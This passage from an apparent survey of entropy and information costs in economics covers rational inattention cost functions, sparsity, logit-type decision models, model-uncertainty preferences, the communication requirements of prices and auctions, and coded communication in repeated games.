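The log-likelihood-ratio cost is proportional to the last column, so it addresses Marschak's complaint that bits do not track the cost of a survey, at least when surveyors can look at the results as they arrive. With more than two states the link is weaker, because a single stream of evidence can produce only some of the signals to which the formula assigns a cost.

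Stopping early makes the cost depend on the prior. If the statistician is already 90% sure of the sign, becoming 99% sure of one sign or the other takes about 137 observations on average instead of 225. The log-likelihood-ratio cost of a given signal, by contrast, is the same whatever the prior. Several economists had criticised Shannon's cost because it varies with beliefs, and it does seem odd for the price of a laboratory test to depend on what the customer expects. But Bloedel and Zhong prove that, under some regularity conditions, every cost that remains after people have exploited all savings from learning in stages must depend on the prior. They propose what they call total information,

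C = Σ pᵢ γᵢⱼ D(μᵢ‖μⱼ)

which differs from the log-likelihood-ratio cost only in multiplying a fixed weight γᵢⱼ by the prior probability pᵢ of the true state. It has constant marginal cost and is also the same whether learning happens in stages or at once. In general it cannot also let people ignore irrelevant distinctions for free, so an economist has to choose between these properties. In the current version, Bloedel and Zhong (2025) add two new cost functions intended to balance such trade-offs.

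### Paying more for close distinctions

Hébert and Woodford (2021), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, keep the assumption about stages but let similar states be harder to tell apart. The modeller chooses neighbourhoods N₁, N₂ and so on, which are groups of similar states and may overlap. People pay only for learning which state is true within a neighbourhood. When the uncertainty inside each neighbourhood is measured by entropy, the function of beliefs is

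F(q) = −Σ cₖ q(Nₖ) H(q|Nₖ)

where q(Nₖ) is the probability of neighbourhood k, H(q|Nₖ) is the entropy of the states inside it, and cₖ is its price. A single neighbourhood that contains every state gives Shannon's cost. If 49 and 51 balls share a neighbourhood but 10 and 90 do not, and no other numbers are possible, telling 10 from 90 is free.

When the state can take any value in a range and the neighbourhoods shrink, the cost becomes the average Fisher information, a statistician's measure of how sharply a signal responds to small changes in the state. If p(t) is the probability of choosing one of two actions in state t, and π(t) is the prior, the cost is proportional to

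∫ π(t) · p′(t)² / [p(t)(1 − p(t))] dt

The cost depends on the square of the slope p′(t), so a sudden jump in behaviour between neighbouring states would have infinite cost. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, shows that when all states are equally likely and one action becomes steadily more attractive as t rises, anyone who learns at all will have an S-shaped response, steepest in the middle. Psychologists have long found such curves when they ask people which of two lights is brighter or which of two weights is heavier. With Shannon's cost and a fixed prize for the right answer, the curve would be a single step.

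In a working paper, *Rational Inattention and Sequential Information Sampling*, Hébert and Woodford derive both Shannon's cost and this one from a model in which people gather evidence continuously and decide when to stop. Sampling over time is therefore not a reason to prefer Shannon's cost.

A model can also keep yes-or-no questions but assign them different costs. *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance* (2019) relaxes Shannon's axioms in this way to obtain an entropy in which some distinctions cost more than others. Bloedel and colleagues propose a similar measure, nested Shannon entropy, in which people first learn which group of similar states they are in and then learn about the states within it. The optimal behaviour resembles the nested logit model, which economists use for choices among groups of similar products.

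The log-likelihood-ratio cost is the only one of these costs whose F changes with the prior, and even it is posterior-separable for any single prior. Posterior separability implies that someone who faces two states never needs more than two actions, however long the menu. Bordoli and Iijima (2025), in *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence*, find this too restrictive, since many subjects in a laboratory experiment with two states used all three available actions. They assume that balanced information costs less than lopsided information. Combining two different signals may then cost less than acquiring them separately, while repeating the same signal saves nothing. Bloedel and colleagues relax the Shannon cost in another direction, with a family of costs that lets accuracy respond more or less strongly to the size of the prize. Such flexibility makes it easier to fit the data,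 but fewer results could then count against the theory.

### Inattention without entropy

Xavier Gabaix's sparsity model does without signals altogether. As Gabaix (2017), in *Behavioral Inattention*, sets it out, a person replaces the true value x of each variable with

m·x + (1 − m)·x₀

where x₀ is a default that comes to mind without thinking and m is attention, from 0 to 1. The person then does whatever would be best if the perceived values were true. The default is often the average, but it can be cruder. For a product that costs $10.85 on average, it might be $10.

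Attention is higher for variables that matter more. In the simplest version, a person weighs the loss from misperceiving a variable against a cost κ per unit of attention. For the manager who adjusts a price when costs change, the best level of attention follows the rational inattention formula with κ in place of λ, so the two models make identical predictions about average prices, including the complete neglect of small variables. Gabaix's manager, however, makes no random errors. With attention m at 0.75, the price always moves by exactly three-quarters of the ideal amount, and the expected loss is 0.125, compared with 0.5 under rational inattention.

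The model is much easier to solve when there are many variables, and it shows that entropy is not necessary for selective attention. It cannot explain why the same person, facing the same facts, chooses differently on different days. Its predictions also depend on how the modeller lists the variables. Someone modelled as attending to the interest rate after inflation may act differently from someone modelled as attending separately to the interest rate and to inflation, while mutual information is the same for both descriptions.

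### What depends on the choice of cost

Maćkowiak and colleagues sort the predictions of rational inattention by the assumptions they require. Random mistakes appear in any model with noisy signals, and most models of costly information imply that people respond more accurately when stakes rise. The predictions that people form consideration sets and that prices jump between a few values require that people can choose any form of signal. Only the exact logit formula, and the result that normally distributed signals are best in problems like the manager's, require the entropy cost.

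In the manager's problem, only some predictions survive a change in the cost of information. Suppose the manager pays for precision, as the log-likelihood-ratio cost implies for a measurement with normal error, at a price that again sets initial attention at 0.75. Attention still falls to 0.5 when the variance of costs halves and to zero when it drops to a quarter, as it did with a price per bit. Greater volatility therefore attracts more attention under either pricing rule. But a second product whose ideal price moves half as much now receives attention of 0.5, whereas the manager ignored it with a price per bit.

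In coordination games, the cost function can determine how many equilibria there are. Suppose an attack on a currency succeeds if enough speculators join, and the number needed depends on the central bank's reserves. Under Shannon's cost, reserves just above and just below a given level are no harder to tell apart than any other two amounts. So if everyone else attacks when reserves are below a certain level, each speculator does well to learn whether reserves are below that level, and many different levels can be equilibrium thresholds. Morris and Ming Yang showed that if the probability of attacking must change gradually with reserves, there is only one equilibrium. Pomatto and colleagues point out that their cost forces such gradual change when nearby states are hard to distinguish, so the two costs could lead to very different accounts of currency crises and bank runs.

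The choice of information cost can also change advice about disclosure. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) studies what happens when a government publishes information that people would otherwise have to gather themselves. Its two main propositions also hold for Fisher information. But in some of its games, publishing nothing is no longer the best policy under mutual information because publishing saves people so much, whereas the saving is never large enough to change the policy under Fisher information.

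### Knowing the facts without seeing what follows

Even for a single decision, a cost that depends only on the final signal can leave out much of the work needed to produce it. Suppose one of two insurance plans, A and B, suits healthy people and the other suits sick people. A customer doesn't know which plan is which or whether they will fall ill. If all four combinations are equally likely, the advice "take A" carries 1 bit, but an adviser starting from nothing would have to find out two facts, worth 2 bits, to give it. If the customer already knew their future health, the advice would still carry 1 bit, but the adviser would have to find out only one fact.

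Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, objects that the standard cost measures how much the final message reveals and not the work needed to construct it. Engh's amended cost is

λ·[η·D(P‖φ) + I]

where P gives the overall probabilities of choosing each kind of plan, φ gives how common each kind is on the market, I is the mutual information between the kind chosen and the customer's health, and η, between 0 and 1, is the relative price of identifying plans. The customer who already knows their health now pays only a fraction η of what the other customer pays. The amendment separates two kinds of fact, but it still charges nothing for combining them.

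A cost defined on beliefs about states cannot include the effort of working out what known facts imply. In *Getting the Picture*, Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) give the example of a Mr. Green, who must realise a capital gain of $400,000 either this year or next. His other income is $100,000 this year and $200,000 next year. Each year he owes the larger of an ordinary tax, which is 30% of income plus 15% of the gain, and a minimum tax, which is 25% of income and gain combined above $100,000. Over the two years, he owes $160,000 if he sells this year and $155,000 if he sells next year.

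Mr. Green knows all these figures, and together they determine the answer. In Shannon's sense he has no uncertainty left, so learning that he should wait conveys no bits and costs nothing at any λ. Yet few people could see the answer just by looking at the figures. An economist could treat the better year as an unknown state with even odds, but the answer would then carry 1 bit however long the arithmetic took, and the person in the model would no longer draw all the conclusions that Bayes' rule requires.

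Akerlof and colleagues instead limit the number of facts that a person can combine at once. Mr. Green can work within the limit by calculating in steps. He adds this year's income to the gain, subtracts $100,000, takes a quarter of the rest, and remembers only the result. He can also take a shortcut and consider only the ordinary tax on the gain. Since that is 15% in either year, he may conclude that the timing makes no difference and sell now, which costs him $5,000. The mistake is predictable from the structure of the tax, because the reason to wait depends on all the facts together and the shortcut uses only one.

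## Other decision models built on entropy

The exponential formula of rational inattention also appears in research that has little to do with attention. Suppose a commuter can cross a river by bridge, tunnel or ferry, with payoffs of 1, 0.8 and 0.4. If the probability of each route is proportional to exp(payoff/λ), and λ is 0.5, the commuter takes the bridge 51% of the time, the tunnel 34% and the ferry 15%. Four research programmes can produce these percentages, but the entropy term represents something different in each: the effort of departing from a habit, players' mistakes, what an analyst does not know about individuals, or doubt about a model. Their predictions differ once the commuter's situation changes.

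### The cost of departing from a default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, describe a person who has a default, q, which gives the probability of each action if the person does not think at all. Thinking turns q into new probabilities p, at a cost proportional to the relative entropy between them. The person maximises

E[U] − λ·D(p‖q)

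and the solution is

p(y) = q(y)·exp[U(y)/λ] / N

where N makes the probabilities add up to 1. (Ortega and Braun write β for 1/λ.) A commuter whose default gives each route the same chance raises the average payoff from 0.73 to 0.84 by thinking, at a cost of 0.05. Always taking the bridge would add another 0.16 to the payoff, but the cost would rise to 0.55.

Part of the argument for this cost comes from physics. A piston that squeezes a single gas molecule into half of its box fixes one bit, namely which half the molecule is in. Each further halving takes the same work, so the work is proportional to the logarithm of the probability of finding the molecule there by chance. Ortega and Braun extend the formula to coins, doors and trains, each with its own cost per bit. Very little about a person's cost per bit can be learned from physics, since the minimum work at body temperature is about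 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit and a human brain uses about 20 joules a second. The formula really rests on three assumptions about effort, which only a logarithm satisfies: the cost of bringing an event about depends only on its probability, rarer events cost more, and the costs of successive steps add up.

Gottwald and Braun (2019) assume less in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, which is also the source of the commuter's payoffs. In their model, each basic step of thought shifts a little probability from a less likely action to a more likely one. This is the reverse of a transfer from rich to poor, the operation that economists use to judge measures of inequality. Any measure of effort that rises with every such step is acceptable, and relative entropy is only one of many. Under some of the others, a person can save effort by splitting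 a decision into stages, for instance by first choosing between road and water. Relative entropy gives the same total either way, and Gottwald and Braun suggest that it measures the part of the effort that even a cleverer strategy cannot avoid.

Like rational inattention, the theory faces the objection that weighing the cost of thinking also takes thought, which leads to an infinite regress. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, reply with a procedure that involves no weighing. The commuter thinks of a route at random, following the default, accepts it with probability exp[(U − U*)/λ], where U* is the highest payoff available, and starts again after a rejection. The commuter always accepts the bridge, accepts the tunnel 67% of the time and accepts the ferry 30% of the time. The procedure takes 1.5 tries on average and produces exactly the percentages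 above, so the commuter only appears to be trading payoff against effort. This stops the regress, but the commuter has to know the highest payoff without knowing which route offers it, and has to accept worse routes at exactly the right rates.

The main evidence comes from an experiment on time pressure. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) gave 30 people puzzles with eight possible answers, one of them correct, and 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds to respond. With less time, people's choices moved towards the answers they gave most often overall. The formula with a default differed from the observed choice probabilities by 0.035 bits on average, compared with 0.050 bits for the plain logit rule, which has no default. Ortega and Stocker estimated the default from the same choices and fitted a separate set of payoffs to each puzzle, so the comparison mostly tests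 what people do when time runs short, and it favours habit over pure chance.

In *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018) had ten people reach for one of four overlapping targets under two time limits. Their movements were more precise when they had more time to plan and when the target was more likely. Their performance was generally close to the best that the theory allows for the information they used.

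### Defaults that people learn

Gottwald and Braun show that when the best action varies with the state, the default that minimizes the expected cost of departing from it is the average of the person's choices over all states, and that this expected cost is then λ times the mutual information between state and action. Rational inattention is therefore the case in which the default is perfectly adapted to the environment. If the environment never changes, a person with such a default stops making mistakes. For example, if the commuter's choices in one week become the default for the next, the bridge's share rises from 51% in the first week to 65% in the second and 98% in the tenth.

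Psychologists study the same formula under the name of policy compression. A policy is a rule that links states to actions, and its complexity is the mutual information between them. Suppose a person sees one of three pictures and presses one of three keys. Key A is correct for two of the pictures, key B is correct for the third, and key C is never correct. Let a correct answer earn 1 and let λ be 0.5. When the third picture appears, a person with a compressed policy presses B 74% of the time and otherwise presses A, because A is usually right. Under the plain logit rule, the person would press B 79% of the time and press A and C equally often otherwise.

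Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, tested such predictions on 200 people in three tasks of this kind. Subjects favoured keys they pressed often overall, and did so more strongly when the pictures shared correct keys or when there was more to remember. Time pressure made their policies simpler and increased this bias. Standard models of learning, including one with a limited working memory, did not reproduce the results. Habit alone does not explain why people's policies were simpler when simplicity reduced their reward only slightly, though it could explain a preference for familiar keys.

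Many earlier experiments could not have detected the difference because it disappears when the best policy uses all actions equally often, as Liu and Gershman (2025) point out in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*. They also extend the theory to people who consider only a few of the available actions, and report that their subjects adjusted both the number of actions they considered and the complexity of their policies to suit the task.

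In a related theory, only turning beliefs into actions has an information cost; learning from experience has none. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, simulate a choice among three options whose average rewards the learner believes to be around −1, 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. When the information cost is low, the learner picks each option about as often as it is likely to be the best, which is a good way to explore. At a moderate cost, the learner always picks the third. At a very high cost, the learner picks all three equally often, but this cannot be optimal, since always picking the third also requires no information and has a higher expected reward. The program starts from equal chances and moves away from them very slowly when the cost is high, so it probably stopped too early.

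### Games in which players make mistakes

In a Nash equilibrium, every player chooses a best response to what the others do. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey relaxed this requirement in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (1995). In the most common version of their quantal response equilibrium, each player follows the plain logit rule, with expected payoffs that account for the other players' mistakes.

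Suppose Row chooses top or bottom and Column chooses left or right. Row gets 4 for top-left, 1 for bottom-right and nothing otherwise, while Column gets 1 whenever Row gets nothing. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays top half the time however large the prize for top-left, because Row's choices only have to keep Column indifferent. Column plays left 20% of the time. In the quantal response equilibrium with λ at 0.5, Row plays top 72% of the time and Column plays left 29%.

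People do respond to their own prizes in this way. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported in 2001 on a game of this type in which they raised one player's payoff for a certain outcome from 80 to 320 cents. The share choosing the corresponding action rose from 48% to 96%, although the Nash prediction was 50% both times. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted their equilibrium to data from earlier experiments, and *Maximum-Entropy Multi-Agent Dynamic Games* (2021) describes the fit as successful in cases where Nash predictions were far off.

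Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok raised the most serious objection to quantal response equilibrium in 2008. If the modeller may choose any distribution for the players' errors, the model can match any pattern of choices in a single game, so a good fit is not evidence for the model. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had already proposed a remedy in 2005 by requiring that players choose better actions more often than worse ones. The logit version meets this requirement and has only one free parameter, λ. Using the same λ for several games is a much harder test than estimating it separately for each.

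Entropy enters the logit rule only through an explanation of the errors people make. In *Probabilistic Choice and Procedurally Bounded Rationality* (2002), Lars-Göran Mattsson and Jörgen Weibull explain these errors with a cost of control. A person knows which action is best but, like a darts player, has to make an effort to carry it out reliably. Under assumptions about how such effort adds up, its cost is proportional to the relative entropy between the probabilities of outcomes with and without effort. The mathematics is the same as Ortega and Braun's. If all outcomes are equally likely without effort, the result is the plain logit rule, which is why Ortega and Braun treat quantal response equilibrium as a special case of their theory.

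### Predicting a distribution

Economists who study statistical equilibrium apply entropy to a whole population. *Statistical Equilibrium Methods in Analytical Political Economy* (Scharfenaker, 2020) surveys their work. These economists try to predict how prices, profits or incomes are distributed, whereas most economic theories predict a single price or rate of profit.

Suppose an analyst knows only that 100 commuters have an average payoff of 0.84. Sending 50 by bridge, 35 by tunnel and 15 by ferry gives that average, and so does a split of 60, 20 and 20, but there are about 120 times as many ways to assign individual commuters to routes in the first case. With 1,000 commuters in the same proportions, the ratio is about 10²¹. The distribution with the most assignments has the highest entropy, and maximising entropy for a given average payoff again leads to shares of 51%, 34% and 15%, without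 assuming that commuters think, make mistakes or even choose.

Scharfenaker distinguishes two schools. One models the random events that move each person or firm from one position to another, and calculates how much time each would spend in every position over an infinite period. The other follows the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who in 1957 treated entropy as a description of what an observer does not know. He argued that the analyst should choose the highest-entropy distribution that agrees with the known facts, since any other would add information the analyst does not have.

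The table compares three of the programmes after each of two separate changes. In the first, the city builds a second bridge identical to the old one, which is the red-bus/blue-bus problem again. In the second, the routes are the original three, but the default changes to a 60% chance for the tunnel and 20% for each of the others. Entries are percentages for bridge, tunnel and ferry, with the two bridges counted together.

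| Programme | Original routes | Second bridge | New default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of departing from a fixed default | 51 / 34 / 15 | 51 / 34 / 15 | 30 / 61 / 9 |
| Plain logit errors | 51 / 34 / 15 | 67 / 23 / 10 | 51 / 34 / 15 |
| Highest entropy with an average payoff of 0.84 | 51 / 34 / 15 | 57 / 25 / 18 | 34 / 59 / 7 |

In the top row, the two bridges divide the old bridge's share of the default, so nothing changes. Ortega and colleagues show that splitting an option this way does not increase search effort either. Under the plain logit rule, by contrast, every new label attracts choices. In the bottom row, the ferry gains passengers because the average payoff must stay at 0.84 even though two of the four routes now have the top payoff. The new default in that row is the analyst's, not the commuters'. When an analyst has such prior information, relative entropy replaces entropy,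 as *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) explains.

The top row depends on treating the two bridges as one option in the default. If people instead thought of four separate routes, the prediction would match that of plain logit errors. Ortega and Braun answer criticism of the logit rule by noting that new options may change both the default and λ. This is plausible, but unless researchers measure the default separately, the theory can fit almost any result.

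A similar complaint applies to statistical equilibrium. Physicists have good reason to hold average energy fixed, because energy is conserved, but no law conserves commuters' payoffs. An analyst who can choose the constraints freely can obtain almost any distribution. Scharfenaker replies that the method assumes no "social laws", and that the constraints should represent institutions and behaviour, such as competition between firms. A good fit then supports a theory of competition only if the theory explains why those constraints hold.

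In Duncan Foley's 1994 theory of markets, traders with the same goods and tastes end up with different outcomes because they trade at different prices, so the market itself creates inequality. In 2017 Scharfenaker and Foley combined the logit rule with competition, in which firms tend to enter industries with high profits and their entry pulls profits down. The resulting distribution has a sharp peak and long tails, and they fitted it to the profit rates of American companies. Researchers of the other school have found that incomes in the United States follow an exponential distribution, except among the richest few percent. The exponential distribution has the highest entropy for a given average, though other processes can produce it too. Harré (2021), in *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics*, finds that mainstream economists have made only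 limited use of maximum-entropy methods and related tools.

### Planning for a model that may be wrong

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent use relative entropy to describe people who do not trust their own probabilities. A decision-maker has a model, q, of how likely each state is, but fears that the true probabilities, p, are different. The value of an action is

min over p of { E_p[u] + θ·D(p‖q) } = −θ ln E_q[exp(−u/θ)]

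as if an opponent chose the probabilities to do harm but paid θ for every nat of departure from the model. A low θ means strong doubts. The probabilities that the opponent would choose are proportional to q·exp(−u/θ).

If a driver meets one of three delays every day, costing 1, 0.8 or 0.4, the city's traffic model might make them equally likely. With θ at 0.5, the driver would plan as if their probabilities were 51%, 34% and 15%. These percentages are the same as the commuter's, but they describe a pessimistic belief rather than how often someone makes each choice. The driver would pay up to 0.79 a day to avoid the delays, although their average cost is 0.73. If the model's probabilities changed to 20%, 60% and 20%, the pessimistic ones would be 30%, 61% and 9%. Someone with such doubts would always take the bridge over the tunnel and the ferry if the payoffs were certain. Ortega and Braun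 obtain the same pessimism from their own formula by making λ negative, but their decision-makers may also choose at random.

Doubt about a model is hard to tell apart from ordinary risk aversion. A driver who fully trusts the traffic model, but whose displeasure grows as the exponential of twice the loss, would also pay exactly 0.79. Hansen and Sargent reply by limiting doubts to models that the available data could not easily rule out, which ties reasonable doubt, unlike risk aversion, to the amount of data. After ten days of records, a statistical test between equal probabilities and the driver's pessimistic ones would be wrong about 23% of the time, so the fear is reasonable. After fifty days it would be wrong only about 5% of the time, and a θ of 0.5 would be harder to defend.

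Most of the evidence comes from financial markets. Hansen, Sargent and Thomas Tallarini found in 1999 that economists cannot tell a household with such doubts from a more patient one using data on consumption and investment, but can using asset prices. Shares have historically earned so much more than safe assets that standard models need implausibly strong risk aversion to explain the gap. Francisco Barillas, Hansen and Sargent showed in 2009 that moderate doubts about the model of economic growth can replace much of that risk aversion. This makes doubt a plausible explanation, but does not show that investors have these doubts. Christopher Sims objected in 2001 that planning for the worst amounts to acting on a particular set of beliefs, which may look unreasonable once written down. Limiting doubts to models that are hard to rule out only partly answers his objection, because a belief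 can be hard to refute and still be unreasonable.

The mathematics is also more complicated when a person has several models. In *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, Hashidate (2026) considers an investor with two forecasts who fears both that each forecast is wrong and that the weights on them are wrong. A single relative-entropy penalty can represent both fears only if the investor has the same θ for each. Otherwise, the investor's caution towards an asset depends on how much of its risk comes from disagreement between the forecasts, so no single θ fits all assets. Applied work often uses a single penalty for convenience, but this is legitimate only if the two fears are equally strong.

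## Theory of limited communication between people

In the models so far, decision-makers learn from the world but not from each other. In a firm or a market, the facts relevant to a decision are usually scattered among many people, who have little time to talk and may not want to share what they know. Shannon developed his theory to study communication, and it gives exact answers about communication that goes on for a long time. But economists reached some of their best-known results in this area without it.

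### Prices as summaries

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner could collect everyone's knowledge of the "particular circumstances of time and place", and that prices make it unnecessary to try. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and users all over the world economise on tin without having heard of the mine.

*The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* (Nisan and Segal, 2006) recounts how Leonid Hurwicz, and Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, turned this claim into mathematics in the 1970s. They asked how many numbers someone would have to announce so that people who know only their own preferences could together confirm that an allocation is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. With 100 people and 10 divisible goods, a price system needs 900 numbers (9 relative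 prices and 891 trades). Under standard assumptions about tastes, no other system needs fewer. James Jordan later showed that the price system is the only one that needs so few numbers and also leaves nobody worse off than they would be without trade. These theorems cover only the final announcement, not the bargaining or adjustment needed to find the right prices.

Economists counted numbers instead of bits because an exact price can have infinitely many digits, which is also Sims's objection to models in which people observe prices perfectly. Every price system would therefore need infinitely many bits, and a count of bits could not rank them. But a count of numbers can be manipulated, because two prices can be sent as one number. For example, 0.25 and 0.68 become 0.2658 when their digits are interleaved. A small error can then distort the message, since a listener who hears 0.27 will decode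 the first price as 0.20 instead of 0.25. Earlier economists excluded such tricks by requiring messages to vary smoothly with people's circumstances. Nisan and Segal instead treat two messages as close only if their meanings are close. They show that if everyone rounds their numbers finely, the bits needed grow in proportion to the count of numbers, so the older measure is informative about real communication.

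Their main result is that any conversation that finds an efficient allocation also reveals prices that support it. Suppose a painting should go to whichever of two people, Anna and Ben, values it more. Someone asks both whether they would pay $50. Anna says yes and Ben says no. These two bits show that Anna should get the painting, and they also reveal a price, $50, at which Anna would buy and Ben would not. Any other conversation that proves Anna should have the painting also reveals a price, because the lowest value consistent with her answers must be at least as high as the highest value consistent with Ben's, and any number between the two will serve as a price. Segal later described a more general version, in which a solution to a social problem comes with a set of alternatives for each person, like a budget, within which that person likes the proposed solution best.

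Prices are therefore necessary, but communicating them may require long messages. A telecommunications company may value two neighbouring radio licences at much more than twice the value of one, so separate prices for each licence may not lead to the best allocation. In general, an efficient auction of L different items between two bidders must reveal a price for each of the 2^L − 1 possible bundles, which is over a billion prices for 30 items. The table shows how the figures for two bidders and 40 items depend on what the auctioneer knows in advance about the bidders' tastes.

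| What the auctioneer knows | Numbers needed for the best allocation | A cheaper alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 trillion | Selling everything as one lot guarantees half the possible value |
| Each extra item adds less value than the last | At least 138 billion | 80 numbers guarantee half the possible value |
| All items are identical | 40 | For a given accuracy, the bits needed rise only with the logarithm of the number of items |
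| A higher price for one item never reduces demand for another | 40 | None needed |

In the first case, guaranteeing more than half the possible value takes at least 138 billion bits, which Nisan and Segal convert into 164 years of continuous typing. That figure is for the worst case. They show that the average burden can also grow exponentially with the number of items, but only for particular distributions of tastes, which they do not claim are realistic. They conclude that anyone who proposes an auction design should say for which tastes it works well. Hayek's claim that prices save communication is correct for divisible goods and standard tastes, but it can fail badly for goods that people want in combination.

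The amount of communication needed also depends on how people arrive at a price. If two bidders value an item between 1 and 2, and an accuracy of one-thousandth is enough, sealed bids take about 10 bits each. An auctioneer who raises the price by a thousandth at a time, and asks each bidder at every step whether they are still in, may need 2,000 bits in total.

### Prices as a channel

Some writers have tried to apply Shannon's theory directly to prices. In his 2017 essay *Hayek Meets Information Theory. And Fails*, Jason Smith correctly objects that a single number cannot carry the thousands of variables behind a crop failure or a change in population. Hayek's point, however, was that buyers do not need to know those variables. A baker, for example, can decide how many blueberry muffins to make from the price of blueberries alone.

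In place of Hayek's account, Smith treats demand and supply as two distributions, with information flowing from one to the other through transactions. If demand consists of n₁ events with I₁ bits each, and supply of n₂ events with I₂ bits each, a perfect market satisfies n₁I₁ = n₂I₂. Writing A for the quantity demanded, B for the quantity supplied and k for I₁/I₂, Smith derives a price of

p = k·A/B

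The formula, which Smith credits to the physicists Peter Fielitz and Guenter Borchardt, implies that log A rises linearly with log B.

The argument leaves out most of what makes something a channel in Shannon's sense. Smith does not give the probability of each output for each input, so nobody can calculate how much information passes or the channel's capacity. Equal amounts of information on both sides do not show that any has passed between them. Two strangers who each toss a coin produce 1 bit each but learn nothing from each other. Smith also does not measure I₁ and I₂. If demand doubles whenever supply quadruples, k is one-half regardless of how many bits an event contains. Economists have long estimated such relationships by fitting straight lines to logarithms, without using entropy.

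Smith's most distinctive prediction is that real prices fall below ideal ones, because some information is lost on the way from demand to supply. This result depends on the assumed direction, since the same algebra would put real prices above the ideal if information flowed from supply to demand. The essay also sensibly points out that the price of a rare car reveals little about supply and demand in general, and that immigrants add to the demand for labour as well as its supply, but neither point needs information theory.

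### Informing a partner through actions

Shannon's tools work much better in repeated games, where long sequences arise naturally. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2006) models a forecaster who knows the future but can inform a partner only through actions that also affect both players' payoffs. Economists often assume instead that talk is free.

One example is a guessing game from *Online Matching Pennies* (2003). A fair coin is tossed repeatedly. Before each toss, a forecaster and a partner guess the outcome simultaneously, and they win the round only if both are right. The forecaster knows the whole sequence in advance, while the partner sees only past tosses and past guesses. If the forecaster always guesses correctly, the partner learns nothing about future tosses, and they win half the time.

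They can do better if the forecaster sometimes guesses wrong on purpose. *Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) describes two simple schemes. In the first, the forecaster uses every second guess to tell the partner the result of a later round. They win all of those later rounds and, by luck, a quarter of the signalling rounds, for an average of 62.5%. In the second, the forecaster divides the tosses into groups of three and signals the more common result in the next group. The partner guesses that result three times and is right at least twice. When the partner is going to be wrong, the forecaster loses nothing by using that round to send the next signal. This scheme wins 70.8% of rounds on average.

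The upper limit comes from counting bits. The forecaster's guesses follow from the tosses, so tosses and guesses together contain exactly 1 bit of uncertainty per round. The partner bases each guess on everything seen so far. An observer who knew only the partner's current guess would know no more than the partner, and would therefore be at least 1 bit uncertain, on average, about the coming toss and the forecaster's guess. Given the partner's guess, there are four possibilities: they win, only the forecaster is wrong, only the partner is wrong, or both are. If they win with probability x, the observer's uncertainty is greatest when the three kinds of loss are equally likely, and it is then h(x) + (1 − x)log₂ 3, where h(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. The best success rate therefore solves

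h(x) + (1 − x)·log₂ 3 = 1

The solution is x = 0.811, since 0.700 + 0.300 = 1. Finch gives the same equation and value. *Coordination using Implicit Communication* (Cuff and Zhao, 2011) gives the best score as 0.82, but its condition for what the players can achieve leads to this equation and so to 0.811.

The players come close to this limit by dividing the game into long blocks of rounds. In each block, the forecaster's deliberate mistakes encode a compressed, slightly inaccurate list of the tosses in the next block, and the partner follows that list. The partner is right 87% of the time and uses 0.45 bits of information per round. The forecaster is wrong in 13% of rounds, but half of these would have been lost anyway because the partner is wrong too.

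If the forecaster could send the same 0.45 bits per round over a separate wire, they would win 87% of the time. *Coordination in distributed networks via coded actions with application to power control* (2015) applies the theory to wireless transmitters and explains the difference. A sender on a separate channel can choose inputs purely to carry information, but here the inputs are also actions with their own consequences. Cuff and Zhao point out that bids in the card game bridge work the same way, because a bid that tells a partner about one's cards may also become the contract one has to play. They also found that the best score in the guessing game is the same even if the partner sees only the forecaster's guesses and never the tosses.

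The general theorem is that the players can achieve a given long-run pattern of tosses and guesses essentially whenever the partner uses no more information than the forecaster sends. In *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, Wittur (2018) finds similar limits when payoffs depend on two rounds in a row, as when today's price affects tomorrow's sales. In this work, entropy follows from the rules of the game rather than from an assumption about how people think, provided that the game is long and the players can agree on an elaborate code beforehand. Ordinary colleagues would be more likely to use something like Finch's schemes.

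### Memory, randomness and reputation

Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada used entropy to study players who have too little randomness or memory. Suppose one player hides a coin in either hand and another guesses where it is. A hider who can choose at random escapes half the time. A hider with only half a random bit per round could favour one hand 89% of the time, but the guesser would always pick that hand, and the hider would escape only 11% of the time. The hider does better by choosing fairly in every second round and predictably in the others, escaping 25% of the time. Neyman and Okada's theorem implies that this is the best possible. Olivier Gossner and Nicolas Vieille showed that a player whose only source of randomness is a biased coin faces the same limit. A coin that lands heads 11% of the time supplies half a bit per toss, and over a long game the hider can convert many biased tosses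 into fewer fair choices.

Memory limits the guesser in a similar way. Suppose the hider makes a random list of 1,000 choices and repeats it forever. Earlier choices in the list don't help predict later ones, so each time the list restarts, the guesser can only use what is already in memory to predict the next 1,000 choices. With 20 bits of memory, the guesser has at most 0.02 bits per choice and can be right at most 58% of the time. With 500 bits, the limit is 89%. *A Survey on Entropy and Economic Behaviour* gives Neyman's general theorem and shows that a guesser with a large enough memory can come arbitrarily close to the limit.

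In a three-player game, two players may want to coordinate secretly against the third, who sees all their actions. The survey reports that they can succeed, even against an opponent with a longer memory, if one of them has enough duplicate actions, which have the same effect on payoffs. That player can then send messages through the choice between duplicates. The survey lists as unsolved even a simple case without duplicates, in which all three players remember the same number of rounds and the third loses only when all three choose the same side of a coin.

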